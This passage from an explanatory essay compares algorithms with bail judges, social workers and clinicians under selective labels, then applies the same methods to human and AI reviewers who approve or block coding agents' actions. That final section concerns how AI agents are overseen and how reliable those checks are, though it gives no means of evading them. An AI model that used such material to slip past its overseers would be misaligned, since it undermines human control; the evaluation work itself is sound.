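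The cases reaching the court could also change. In the same month as Philadelphia's bail reform, prosecutors announced a new charging policy for marijuana possession, shoplifting and prostitution, and the number of such cases fell. Ouss and Stevenson excluded these offences so that the change wouldn't distort their comparison. The cause here was a charging policy rather than a release rule, but the drop shows that caseloads can shift quickly. Under a rule like Kentucky's, police or prosecutors who wanted someone held could choose a more serious charge. An AI trained on old charges would then judge people who differ from those in its data.

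Other agencies may respond by changing what release involves. After Illinois ended money bail in 2023, its pretrial agency announced that it would extend electronic monitoring to 70 of the state's 102 counties, many of which hadn't used it before (Sanders 2023, *Not an alternative*, written for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group). How people behaved when released earlier in those counties might not predict how people behave with ankle monitors.

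Ouss and Stevenson partly address these concerns. Even magistrates who were already lenient before Philadelphia's reform used cash bail considerably less after it, without a detectable rise in misconduct. Magistrates could therefore probably relax conditions further, at least for less serious offences. But because detention didn't change, this doesn't show what would happen if an AI released many more people. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate, but that estimate depends heavily on the rest of the system staying the same. Their comparison at judges' existing release rates depends less on this assumption, because the AI would change who is in jail but not how many people are.

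## Are the experts and the AI pursuing the same goal?

A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may have misjudged the risk, or may have cared more about something else, such as preventing violence, treating races equally or keeping a parent at home. An omitted payoff is a goal that the judge pursues but the measured outcome leaves out. Quasi-random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it only helps recover missing values of the outcome the researchers chose.

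Suppose a court has to release one of two groups of 100 defendants and jail the other. The table shows what each group would do if released.

| | Would miss court | Would be arrested for violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people charged with shoplifting | 30 | 1 |
| 100 people charged with assault | 10 | 9 |

An algorithm trained on missed court dates would release the people charged with assault. A judge might release the shoplifters, which looks much worse on missed court dates but leads to eight fewer violent arrests. If one violent arrest is as bad as w missed court dates, the judge's choice is better whenever

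30 + w < 10 + 9w,

or w > 2.5. Most people would probably put w well above that.

### Other crimes, race and family ties

New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, but judges may also have considered crime. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked how their algorithm, trained only on missed court dates, would affect other outcomes if it released the same share of defendants as the judges did.

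| Outcome | Change compared with the judges |
| --- | --- |
| Missed court | −24.7% |
| Any new arrest | −11.1% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | −15.0% |
| Arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

All four fall because defendants at high risk of one outcome tend to be at high risk of the others. Among released defendants in the riskiest 1% for missing court, 62.7% were arrested again and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. The algorithm therefore does better however a judge weighs these outcomes, as long as the weights are the same for every defendant. An algorithm trained on the most serious crimes could reduce their rate by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and still do better than the judges on missed court dates. These figures rely on the same imputed outcomes as the main results, so they would be too favourable if judges noticed signs of violence that the files don't record.

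The algorithm had no access to race, but it used features that can be correlated with race. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of the defendants the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would jail. Kleinberg and colleagues made the algorithm stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. Missed court dates still fell by almost as much. They also fell when the researchers capped each group's share of the jail population at its share of all defendants. A concern for the racial makeup of the jail therefore can't explain why the judges did worse.

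The data don't include employment or family ties, so Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 Philadelphia experiment. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their own goals would have had no reason to change. This is weak evidence, because judges may follow official guidelines to avoid blame even when they would prefer a different decision.

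### Why compare at the same release rate?

Even with a single outcome, someone has to weigh released offenders against needless detentions. Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate avoids this. Suppose T of N defendants would offend if released. If a decision-maker releases R people, of whom a offend, then

needless detentions = (N − R) − (T − a).

N and T are the same for the judge and the algorithm. If R is also the same, an algorithm that releases 20 fewer offenders than the judge must also make 20 fewer needless detentions. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better regardless of their relative importance.

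This no longer works when release rates differ. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 120 offend, and an algorithm releases 850, of whom 125 offend. The algorithm releases 45 more people who do not offend and five more who do, so it is better only if releasing one offender is less bad than needlessly detaining nine people.

A comparison at a fixed release rate therefore can't show what the release rate should be. It also treats all needless detentions as equally bad, although jailing a single parent may do more harm than jailing someone else. And it doesn't solve the problem of omitted payoffs, which arises in the shoplifting example even though the judge and the algorithm both release 100 people.

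### Testing for mistakes without knowing the goal

Researchers can test whether any goal of a plausible kind would explain a judge's decisions, without having to guess the goal. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops such a test. It assumes that judges weigh the two errors against each other, but lets the weights differ between judges and depend on a few recorded features of the defendant, such as race and age. All other recorded features, and anything the judge learns in the courtroom, can affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.

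Such a judge has a highest acceptable risk, t, for defendants of a given race and age. If the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate, everyone the judge releases has a risk of at most t, given what the judge knows, and everyone the judge jails has a risk of at least t. Among defendants of the same race and age, it follows that

misconduct rate of any released group ≤ t ≤ misconduct rate of any jailed group, had the judge released it.

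This holds no matter how much private information the judge has, because the average of several risks below t is also below t. If a released group is riskier than a jailed group, no value of t fits the decisions. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

We can't observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court, but quasi-random assignment puts an upper limit on the number. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and five of the 95 miss court. If all 100 were released, at most ten would miss court, because only five more people would go free. Another judge releases 80 of every 100 similar defendants, and three of the 80 miss court. At most seven of the 20 this judge jails, or 35%, would therefore have missed court. The same judge releases 60 of every 100 high-risk defendants of the same race and age, and 27 of those 60, or 45%, miss court.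 A judge who accepts a 45% risk has no reason to jail people whose average risk is at most 35%.

The test needs limits on both preferences and missing outcomes, but it doesn't require monotonicity or extrapolation to full release. The working-paper version, Rambachan (2022), proves that if every recorded feature can affect the weights, almost any decisions can be explained by giving each type of defendant a different t. If the missing outcomes can take any value, we can't rule out that the judge knew exactly who would miss court.

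### How many New York judges failed?

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 in total. Because the recorded features defined 134,062 types of defendant, with only about four cases per type, the paper sorted defendants into tenths by predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' cases. The last column of the table accounts for the possibility that some of the 25 judges could fail by chance.

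| Features that may affect the weights | Judges who failed | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of the judges, or five of the 25, make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be much higher, because the test can miss small mistakes. In theory, allowing judges more kinds of preference cannot increase the number who fail the test, so the higher figures in the last row must come from chance or from how the researchers grouped the cases.

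The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. For example, a judge might think two groups have risks of 67% and 33% when the true figures are 80% and 20%. These judges underreacted to differences in risk wherever the estimates were precise enough to show a direction.

The largest mistakes all involved defendants in the riskiest or safest fifth, and at least three quarters involved Black defendants. No judge failed the test when the researchers applied it only to the middle three fifths. This doesn't prove that judges assess those cases well, because differences in risk are smaller there and mistakes are harder to detect.

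Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated the share of decisions that the mistakes affect. Among judges who failed before the correction, the median share was at least 31% when race and age could affect the weights. Chance errors in the misconduct rates tend to inflate this estimate, so it is less reliable than the finding that some judges fail.

### Could other preferences explain the failures?

The main objection to the test is that judges may care about something it leaves out. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the files don't record. Parents of young children may be more likely to miss a hearing, but jailing them may also do more harm. A judge could then reasonably release parents with a 45% risk and jail other people with a 35% risk, but the test would count this as a mistake.

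Only some preferences could explain the failures this way. Leniency towards people without a criminal record could not, because it would lead judges to jail fewer low-risk defendants, and the judges who failed jailed too many of them. The seriousness of the charge is more plausible. A judge might release shoplifters who often miss court and jail people accused of violence who would probably attend. One version of the test lets the weights depend on whether the charge is a felony, but this captures seriousness only roughly, because some felonies are far more serious than others.

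Using other outcomes partly answers this objection. At least 64% of judges failed when misconduct meant either missing court or any new arrest. At least 20% failed when missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests were separate outcomes. But the working paper's formula for several outcomes adds them up, so a violent arrest counts no more than a missed hearing. A judge who considers violence ten times worse could fail without misjudging any risk.

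Another reply is that New York's judges were legally supposed to consider family ties only as evidence of whether the defendant would return to court. A judge who released parents for their children's sake might predict their return accurately, but would be pursuing a goal that the law excluded.

### When would replacing judges help?

Rambachan also compared the judges with an algorithm under different assumptions about how bad a needless detention is relative to a missed court date. The comparison uses the worst result for each that is consistent with the bounds and the sampling error.

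For judges who failed the test, an algorithm that decided every case did better under most assumptions. But if a needless detention was 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, the algorithm's worst-case result was no better than the judges' and could be up to 25% worse. An algorithm that decided only the riskiest fifth and the safest fifth of cases, and left the rest to the judge, never did worse than the judge alone and improved the result by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm decide every case could also make results worse for judges who passed the test.

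These results seem to conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that their algorithm did better than each of the 25 busiest judges. Rambachan's explanation is that judges may have useful private information about the middle cases. The methods also differ. Rambachan compares worst-case results, and an algorithm's worst-case result can be worse than a judge's even when the algorithm actually does better. Rambachan's algorithm was also cruder, because it treated everyone of the same race, age group and tenth of predicted risk alike. The evidence for replacing judges is therefore strongest for the riskiest and safest defendants, and it is less clear whether an algorithm should decide the rest.

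### An arrest is not a crime

Even if everyone agrees that the goal is to prevent crime, the records only show arrests. Some crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for crimes they didn't commit. Suppose 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police catch 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, so the recorded rates are 16% and 8%. An algorithm trained on arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

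A leniency design wouldn't reveal this error, because strict and lenient judges both receive people from both neighbourhoods and the same faulty measure applies to all of them. A judge who knew about the difference in policing and didn't let it affect their risk assessments would look worse than the algorithm. Researchers could correct the rates if they knew what share of offenders the police catch (16% / 0.8 = 20%), but court files don't contain that information.

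Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train models when the recorded outcome is an imperfect substitute for the real one and decisions also affect outcomes. They found that earlier methods of correcting for imperfect outcome measures could be very unreliable in this setting. Missed court dates are less vulnerable to mismeasurement, because the court observes whether a defendant appears.

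### People who would behave the same way

The jail's racial makeup is only one measure of fairness. Another is whether white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released receive the same risk scores. Checking this requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which the data don't include. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) estimated the averages they needed by using differences in release rates among New York's judges to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone.

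They studied algorithms that add up points for each recorded feature. An algorithm of this kind can produce a racial gap without using race. For example, past policing may have given Black defendants more convictions than white defendants who would behave the same way. If they are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction, and a conviction adds 15 points to the risk score, this feature adds 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points to the gap. The total gap is the sum over all features:

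gap = Σ (racial difference in the feature, for the same behaviour × the feature's weight in the score).

Arnold and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with 12 features gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points, or 8%, higher than white defendants who would behave the same way. At New York City's average detention rate, the algorithm would recommend release about 5% less often for Black defendants. That is similar to the 4.2-point gap the same researchers had estimated for the city's judges.

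To remove the gap, they subtracted the racial difference from each feature before training the algorithm. The new algorithm's mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions are from outcomes, was also 12.1% lower. They call the combination of no racial gap and lower error a "free lunch", although removing the gap slightly reduced accuracy. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which by itself reduced the error by about 12.5%. The researchers used the extrapolated averages both to build the new algorithm and to measure its error, so the gain depends on the trend continuing up to full release.

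The method also assumes that recorded misconduct is accurate. If police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the new algorithm will still overestimate their risk. Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which makes biased arrests a less likely explanation for the gap.

The new algorithm may also create a legal problem. Giving Black defendants higher scores than other defendants who would behave the same way may count as disparate impact under US law, but removing the gap means using race explicitly, which may count as disparate treatment. An algorithm also generally can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so whether it is fairer than a judge can depend on the definition, even when all the outcomes are known.

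### Valuing decisions by what they change

As with the heart attack tests, knowing that a case is high-risk doesn't show whether intervening would help. This matters for cash bail, because many defendants pay it and go home. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types by what they would do under each decision.

| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
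| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A risk score can't separate preventable cases from hopeless ones, because people of both types would be arrested again if released without bail. A triage score would give the probability that a case belongs to each type. The court would then choose a value for each combination of decision and type, such as a penalty for imposing bail on someone who was safe anyway.

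The records never show the same defendant's outcome both with and without bail, so the share of each type is unknown. Suppose 40% of a group would be arrested again if no bail were set, and 10% if it were. The group could be 60% safe, 30% preventable and 10% hopeless, or 50% safe, 40% preventable and 10% backlash.

Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the value of a decision to be the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. The average value then depends only on the 40% and the 10%, so it is the same for both mixtures. Under this restriction, a court can't give special weight to one type, such as an extra penalty for backlash cases, without changing the value of at least one other type.

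They illustrate the approach with 9,855 cases from a trial in Utah that randomised whether judges saw a risk assessment. The trial didn't randomise bail, so the researchers have to assume that judges had no information that the researchers lack. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests. They report that triage scores and risk scores can lead to substantially different conclusions about which decisions are best. They propose a framework rather than a finished score, and courts would still have to agree on the values to put into it.

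## What do randomised experiments show that these designs cannot?

A court can randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees an AI's recommendation, as in the Utah trial, even though it can rarely randomise who pays bail. This directly compares humans deciding alone with humans deciding with an AI's help, whereas leniency designs mostly test whether an AI would do better in the expert's place.

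### Randomising the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to 2019. At a first hearing, the judge either set cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA adds up points for the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal record, then recommends one of the two decisions. The interim results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, and a single judge.

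The judge can make two kinds of error. A miss is a defendant released without bail who is then arrested again. A false alarm is a defendant who has to post bail but would not have been arrested again without it. Because of selective labels, the records show the misses but not the false alarms.

The trial can still measure how the recommendation changes the number of false alarms. Call a defendant harmless if release without bail would not lead to a new arrest. The judge either releases a harmless defendant without bail or raises a false alarm, so

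false alarms = all harmless defendants − harmless defendants released.

Nobody knows the number of harmless defendants. But because a lottery decided which cases came with a recommendation, it is the same on average in both groups, and it cancels when we subtract one group's false alarms from the other's:

change in false alarms = harmless defendants released without the recommendation − harmless defendants released with it.

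Both of these numbers are on record. The table gives them per 1,000 cases, calculated from the trial's counts.

| | Without the recommendation | With it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released without bail, arrested again | 223.8 | 213.1 | −10.7 |
| Released without bail, not arrested again | 523.9 | 530.6 | +6.7 |
| Cash bail | 252.4 | 256.3 | +3.9 |

With the recommendation, the judge made 10.7 fewer misses and 6.7 fewer false alarms per 1,000 cases, so the error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. The error rate itself is unknown. Without the recommendation, it could be anywhere from 22.4%, if none of the bail decisions were false alarms, to 47.6%, if all of them were.

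This method doesn't need monotonicity or a trend that continues up to full release. It also avoids dividing by a small difference in release rates, the step that makes leniency designs so imprecise. It does need a form of exclusion: the recommendation must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. That is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation.

The fall of 1.7 points is well within chance error, but the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the true effect could be anything from 9 points fewer errors to 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

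The judge's behaviour explains part of this result. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with the tool by only 5.6 points, and the share of defendants with cash bail stayed at about 25%. Because the advice changed few decisions, it couldn't have prevented many errors. An experiment in Manhattan in the early 1960s changed decisions much more. A simple risk tool, combined with phone reminders, raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates.

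Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where the recommendation would help most. They found that the judge should see it only for defendants with high scores for missing court and for new crimes, plus a warning of violence. Even this policy would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Why the trial can only bound the tool's own performance

The trial had no group of cases decided by the tool. The tool's recommendation is known for every case, but the cancellation argument would also require the number of harmless defendants the tool would release. Some of those defendants had to post bail, so their outcomes are missing.

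In the cases without a recommendation, the judge and the tool disagreed about 284 defendants. The judge released 195 for whom the tool would have set bail, and set bail for 89 whom the tool would have released. The difference in false alarms is therefore

tool's false alarms − judge's false alarms = harmless among the 195 − harmless among the 89.

The first number is recorded, but the second could be anything from 0 to 89. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the tool makes more false alarms, whatever the missing outcomes are.

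The cases in which the judge saw the tool's recommendation narrow the range. Where the tool recommended release, the judge released 89% of defendants after seeing the recommendation and 85% without it. The group with the recommendation shown therefore has fewer missing outcomes and, like a lenient judge's cases, gives tighter limits on what the whole group would have done if released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would make substantially more false alarms than the judge, but generally found no significant difference in misses. They also asked Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to decide using only the PSA's inputs. It too made more false alarms than the judge, and more errors overall. We can infer little from this about current models, or about models given more facts about each case.

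### Why do other bail studies favour the algorithm?

These results seem to contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, whose algorithm outperformed New York's judges, and those of Angelova and colleagues, who estimated that 90% of judges did worse than a simple tool. The studies differ in at least four ways.

The New York algorithm was more sophisticated than the PSA and was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases. But the tool that Angelova and colleagues studied was also a points system based on a few facts, so the PSA's simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

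The PSA also used a lower cutoff than the judge, recommending cash bail for 36% of defendants while the judge set it for 25%. The other two studies adjusted the algorithm's cutoff until it released as many people as the judges did. Without this adjustment, a tool can rank defendants better than the judge and still make more false alarms because it flags more people.

| | Bail set | Of whom would be arrested again | False alarms | Misses |
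| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 250 | 90 | 160 | 190 |
| Tool | 360 | 150 | 210 | 130 |

The tool makes 50 more false alarms than the judge and 60 fewer misses. But 42% of the people it picks out are risky, compared with 36% of those the judge picks out. If the tool set bail only for the 250 people it rates riskiest, at least 104 of them would be risky, and it would make fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the judge.

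Because the release rates differ, the result also depends on how bad each error is. In Dane County, the judge clearly does better than the PSA only if a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. The data don't show which is better at any lower weight the researchers tried. A policy of never setting cash bail does better than the judge once a false alarm is roughly twice as bad as a miss. The two thresholds are close, which suggests that much of the judge's advantage over the PSA comes from setting cash bail less often.

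Finally, the Dane County results come from one judge, who could be among the minority who do better than an algorithm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by varying them and holding everything else fixed. But they tested the PSA and Llama 3 only at the cutoffs those systems used, so their results can't separate the quality of a tool's ranking from its cutoff. The results also can't separate the tool's effect from the judge's. The Dane County trial's data are public, so a researcher could move the PSA's cutoff until it recommended bail in 25% of cases, which would show whether its ranking is worse than the judge's. For now, the trial is good evidence against following the PSA's current recommendations, but weak evidence that judges rank defendants better than algorithms do.

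### Judges who learn from the tool

The trial also relies on a recommendation in one case not affecting the judge's later decisions. A judge who sees the tool's reasoning in half of all cases might start applying it to the other half. Suppose judges err in 30% of cases if they never see the tool and 24% if they always see it. If a judge in a trial learns from the tool and errs in only 26% of the cases without it, the measured benefit will be 2 percentage points instead of 6.

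Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of a tool into two parts:

full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is what happens the first time someone uses the tool, and the habituation effect is the further change after long use. A tool might help at first, then help less as people start to ignore its alerts, or do harm as they stop checking for mistakes. The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who have lost access to the tool and people who never had it, which shows whether relying on the tool has eroded their skills.

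Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They show that randomising case by case gives biased results if users become too trusting, tire of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the tool. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. This removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier, and it needs many decision-makers, so a trial with one judge couldn't use it.

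In Dane County, the researchers analysed only first arrests to make this kind of carry-over less likely. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of it, but its test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Deciding which families to investigate

A larger trial found that an algorithm's advice did help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a county in Colorado where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and choose about 30% of them. The algorithm scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It doesn't use the new allegation, so the workers always have important information that the algorithm lacks.

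Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomised 4,681 children by household, so a child who was reported again stayed in the same group. The workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, so comparing the two groups avoids the selective labels problem.

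Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them, so the evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not strong.

The workers investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores, so they didn't get these results by following the algorithm. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams decided not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left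 them more time to discuss what had changed.

The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best it could have done. They assumed it would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and sorted the children in the group without the tool into four types.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
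| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers investigated | Harm as recorded | Harm as recorded, assuming the investigation did no good |
| Workers did not investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit | Harm as recorded |

Both assumptions favour the algorithm, because it loses nothing by skipping children the workers visited and gains a benefit for each child they missed. Even so, the workers with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than about one standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, since children who entered foster care differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation.

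Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the algorithm did better than either would alone. The trial supports the claim that they did better than workers without it, but the difference from the best case for the algorithm alone was not statistically significant. The best-case calculation also can't show whether the algorithm would beat unaided workers, because its assumptions guarantee that the algorithm does at least as well as they do. The algorithm was also at a serious disadvantage because it knew nothing about the allegation that the team was meeting to discuss, so the result may not hold for an AI that could read the report.

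The trial could also be affected by repeated exposure, because the same workers handled both groups. Grimon and Mills saw no clear sign of learning over time, but their estimates for each period are imprecise. If workers did apply what they had learned to the control families, the true benefit is larger than the estimate.

### Second opinions at two Nigerian clinics

The standard used to judge a decision can matter as much as the randomisation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a large language model (LLM) at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. The LLM then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. The researchers therefore had one plan made without the LLM's help and one made with it for each of 660 patients.

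A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so neither plan affected the patient's care. Afterwards the physician rated both plans without knowing which was which. A software error had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks, so these ratings cover only the last 491 patients, for whom the order was random.

The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered any. Unlike the heart attack study, this one therefore also had results for patients whom neither the health worker nor the physician would have tested.

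The LLM's comments led workers to change the diagnosis for 41% of patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. The workers liked the advice. Academic physicians who read the notes but hadn't met the patients rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. In the laboratory results, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more that came back negative for the other two conditions, and they didn't detect significantly more illness.

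The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's decision as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved the plan closer to the physician's decision, so their review did little to filter out bad advice.

A remote reviewer can judge whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the notes omit an important symptom. An LLM working from the same notes can make a plan more coherent without correcting what the worker missed. The LLM's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but the improved advice closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

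Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That seems fair for the prototype they tested, but newer models may give better advice, and one that could question the patient directly might gather more information. The workers also knew their plans would not be used, which may have made them less careful. The study's more lasting finding is that expert reviewers who see only the written record can prefer the AI-assisted decision when people with better information find no improvement. This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on experts reading case files.

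### Cases with known answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by testing people and AI on cases with known answers. Brodeur and colleagues compared a language model with physicians on such medical cases. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. The system reached the right diagnosis more often than the physicians.

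These tests compare an AI working alone with humans working alone on the same cases, without needing bounds or extrapolation. If the AI clearly does better, that is strong evidence that it is better at diagnosing from a case file. The tests don't show whether patients would be better off, which also depends on treatment and on what patients say when nobody has written down their history. The Kano study suggests that this last factor can matter a great deal.

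The choice of cases can also reintroduce selective labels, because a case has a known answer only if someone established it. For example, a collection of skin lesions with biopsy results leaves out most lesions that no doctor thought worth removing. An AI could do very well on such a collection and still raise many false alarms among ordinary patients.

When the correct answers are known, researchers can also compare all three ways of deciding. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, re-analysed two studies in which doctors judged the same images with and without AI. They scored each forecast as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A doctor who gives a 70% chance to a disease that is present scores 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91. The table compares the doctors' average scores with AI help to those of each alternative.

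| | Compared with doctors alone | Compared with the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, four settings | +0.002 to +0.019 | −0.014 to −0.025 |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.084 | −0.021 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.071 | −0.033 |

In all six settings, the doctors did better with the AI than without it, though two of the gains on X-rays could have been due to chance. But they also did worse than the AI would have done alone. A trial that compared only doctors with and without AI would have looked like a success, because it would not have measured the AI's performance alone. By contrast, on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people working with the AI agent solved 31.11% of the tasks, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone.

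Testing both alternatives on every task is expensive, so Khosravi and Huo propose repeating only a random sample, some with the human alone and some with the AI alone. For each task, they predict how the alternative would have done and correct the prediction if they repeat the task:

estimated gain = team's result − predicted result − (R / q) × (actual result − predicted result).

R is 1 if they repeat the task and 0 if not, and q is the probability of repeating it. If q is 0.2, each correction counts five times, so that it also stands in for four similar tasks that nobody repeated. The average is then right even if the predictions are poor. The method sets a higher q for tasks that are hard to predict or cheap to repeat, and for whichever of the two comparisons is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder, the method correctly detected that the team beat both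 alternatives in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method at the same cost. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did so in 39% of runs, compared with 44% for the standard method.

Repeating a task helps only if someone can score the new result. A programmer can attempt the same task without the AI agent and run the same tests on the code. A judge could reread an old file without the AI's recommendation, but if the judge now decides to release someone whom the court jailed, no one can observe what that person would have done if released.

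## Can the method test AI against expert overseers?

An overseer who approves or blocks an AI system's actions is in much the same position as a bail judge. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, may ask permission before it deletes files or sends data to another computer. The records of these decisions have selective labels, because people can see whether an action does harm only if the overseer approves it.

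OpenAI and Anthropic both offer AI reviewers that can take over this job from the users of their coding agents. There seems to be no published study that applies a leniency design to the oversight of AI systems. Whether such a study could work depends on whether the AI only gives opinions during the test or also makes some of the decisions.

### An AI that only gives opinions

Suppose human reviewers make every decision, and an AI records in the background what it would have done. If the reviewers never see the AI's opinion, this is the same situation as with the New York bail algorithm. A leniency design then needs four things:

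- Interchangeable reviewers, so that any of them could have received any case in the pool.
- Random routing, at least within a shift or a type of action.
- Reviewers who differ in how much they approve.
- A record of whether each approved action did harm, kept in the same way whoever approved it.

Coding agents usually fail the first two conditions, because each user reviews their own agent's actions. A user who approves everything may also be giving the agent harmless work.

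The best records probably come from organisations whose staff work through a common queue, as patent examiners do in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' example. Online moderation also produces very large records. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) describes communities where a few moderators review thousands or even millions of actions. Algorithms flag some of these actions, and a person makes the final decision. But on Wikipedia, which the paper studies, moderators largely choose what to check, so the riskiest edits may go to particular people.

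Even with good records, missing outcomes matter more here than in bail because harm is rarer. Suppose reviewers approve 9,000 of 10,000 actions, of which 90 turn out to be harmful, and the AI would approve 9,200. The most lenient reviewers, who see the same mix of actions, approve 9,150 of those 9,200, and 55 of the 9,150 are harmful. Only 50 outcomes are missing, but any number of them could be harmful, so the AI could let through anywhere from 55 to 105 harmful actions. The human figure of 90 is within that range, so the bounds can't show who is better.

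Reviewers' leniency may also change during the day. In an experiment by Anthropic, described below, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A study would have to compare reviewers who had been working for about the same length of time.

### An AI that decides a random share of cases

Many of these problems disappear if the AI decides a random share of the cases. This is technically simple for coding agents. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes its AI reviewer feature as a "reviewer swap" because one setting determines whether a request goes to a person or to the AI. A company could choose the setting at random.

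Suppose it sends 10,000 cases to each.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Approved and harmful | 90 | 70 |
| Approved and harmless | 8,910 | 9,130 |

The AI lets through 20 fewer harmful actions. By the same cancellation argument as in the Dane County trial, it also blocks 9,130 − 8,910 = 220 fewer harmless ones.

Like that trial, this one doesn't need monotonicity, so the AI and the human reviewers can rank actions in completely different orders. The human reviewers can also divide their half among themselves in any way.

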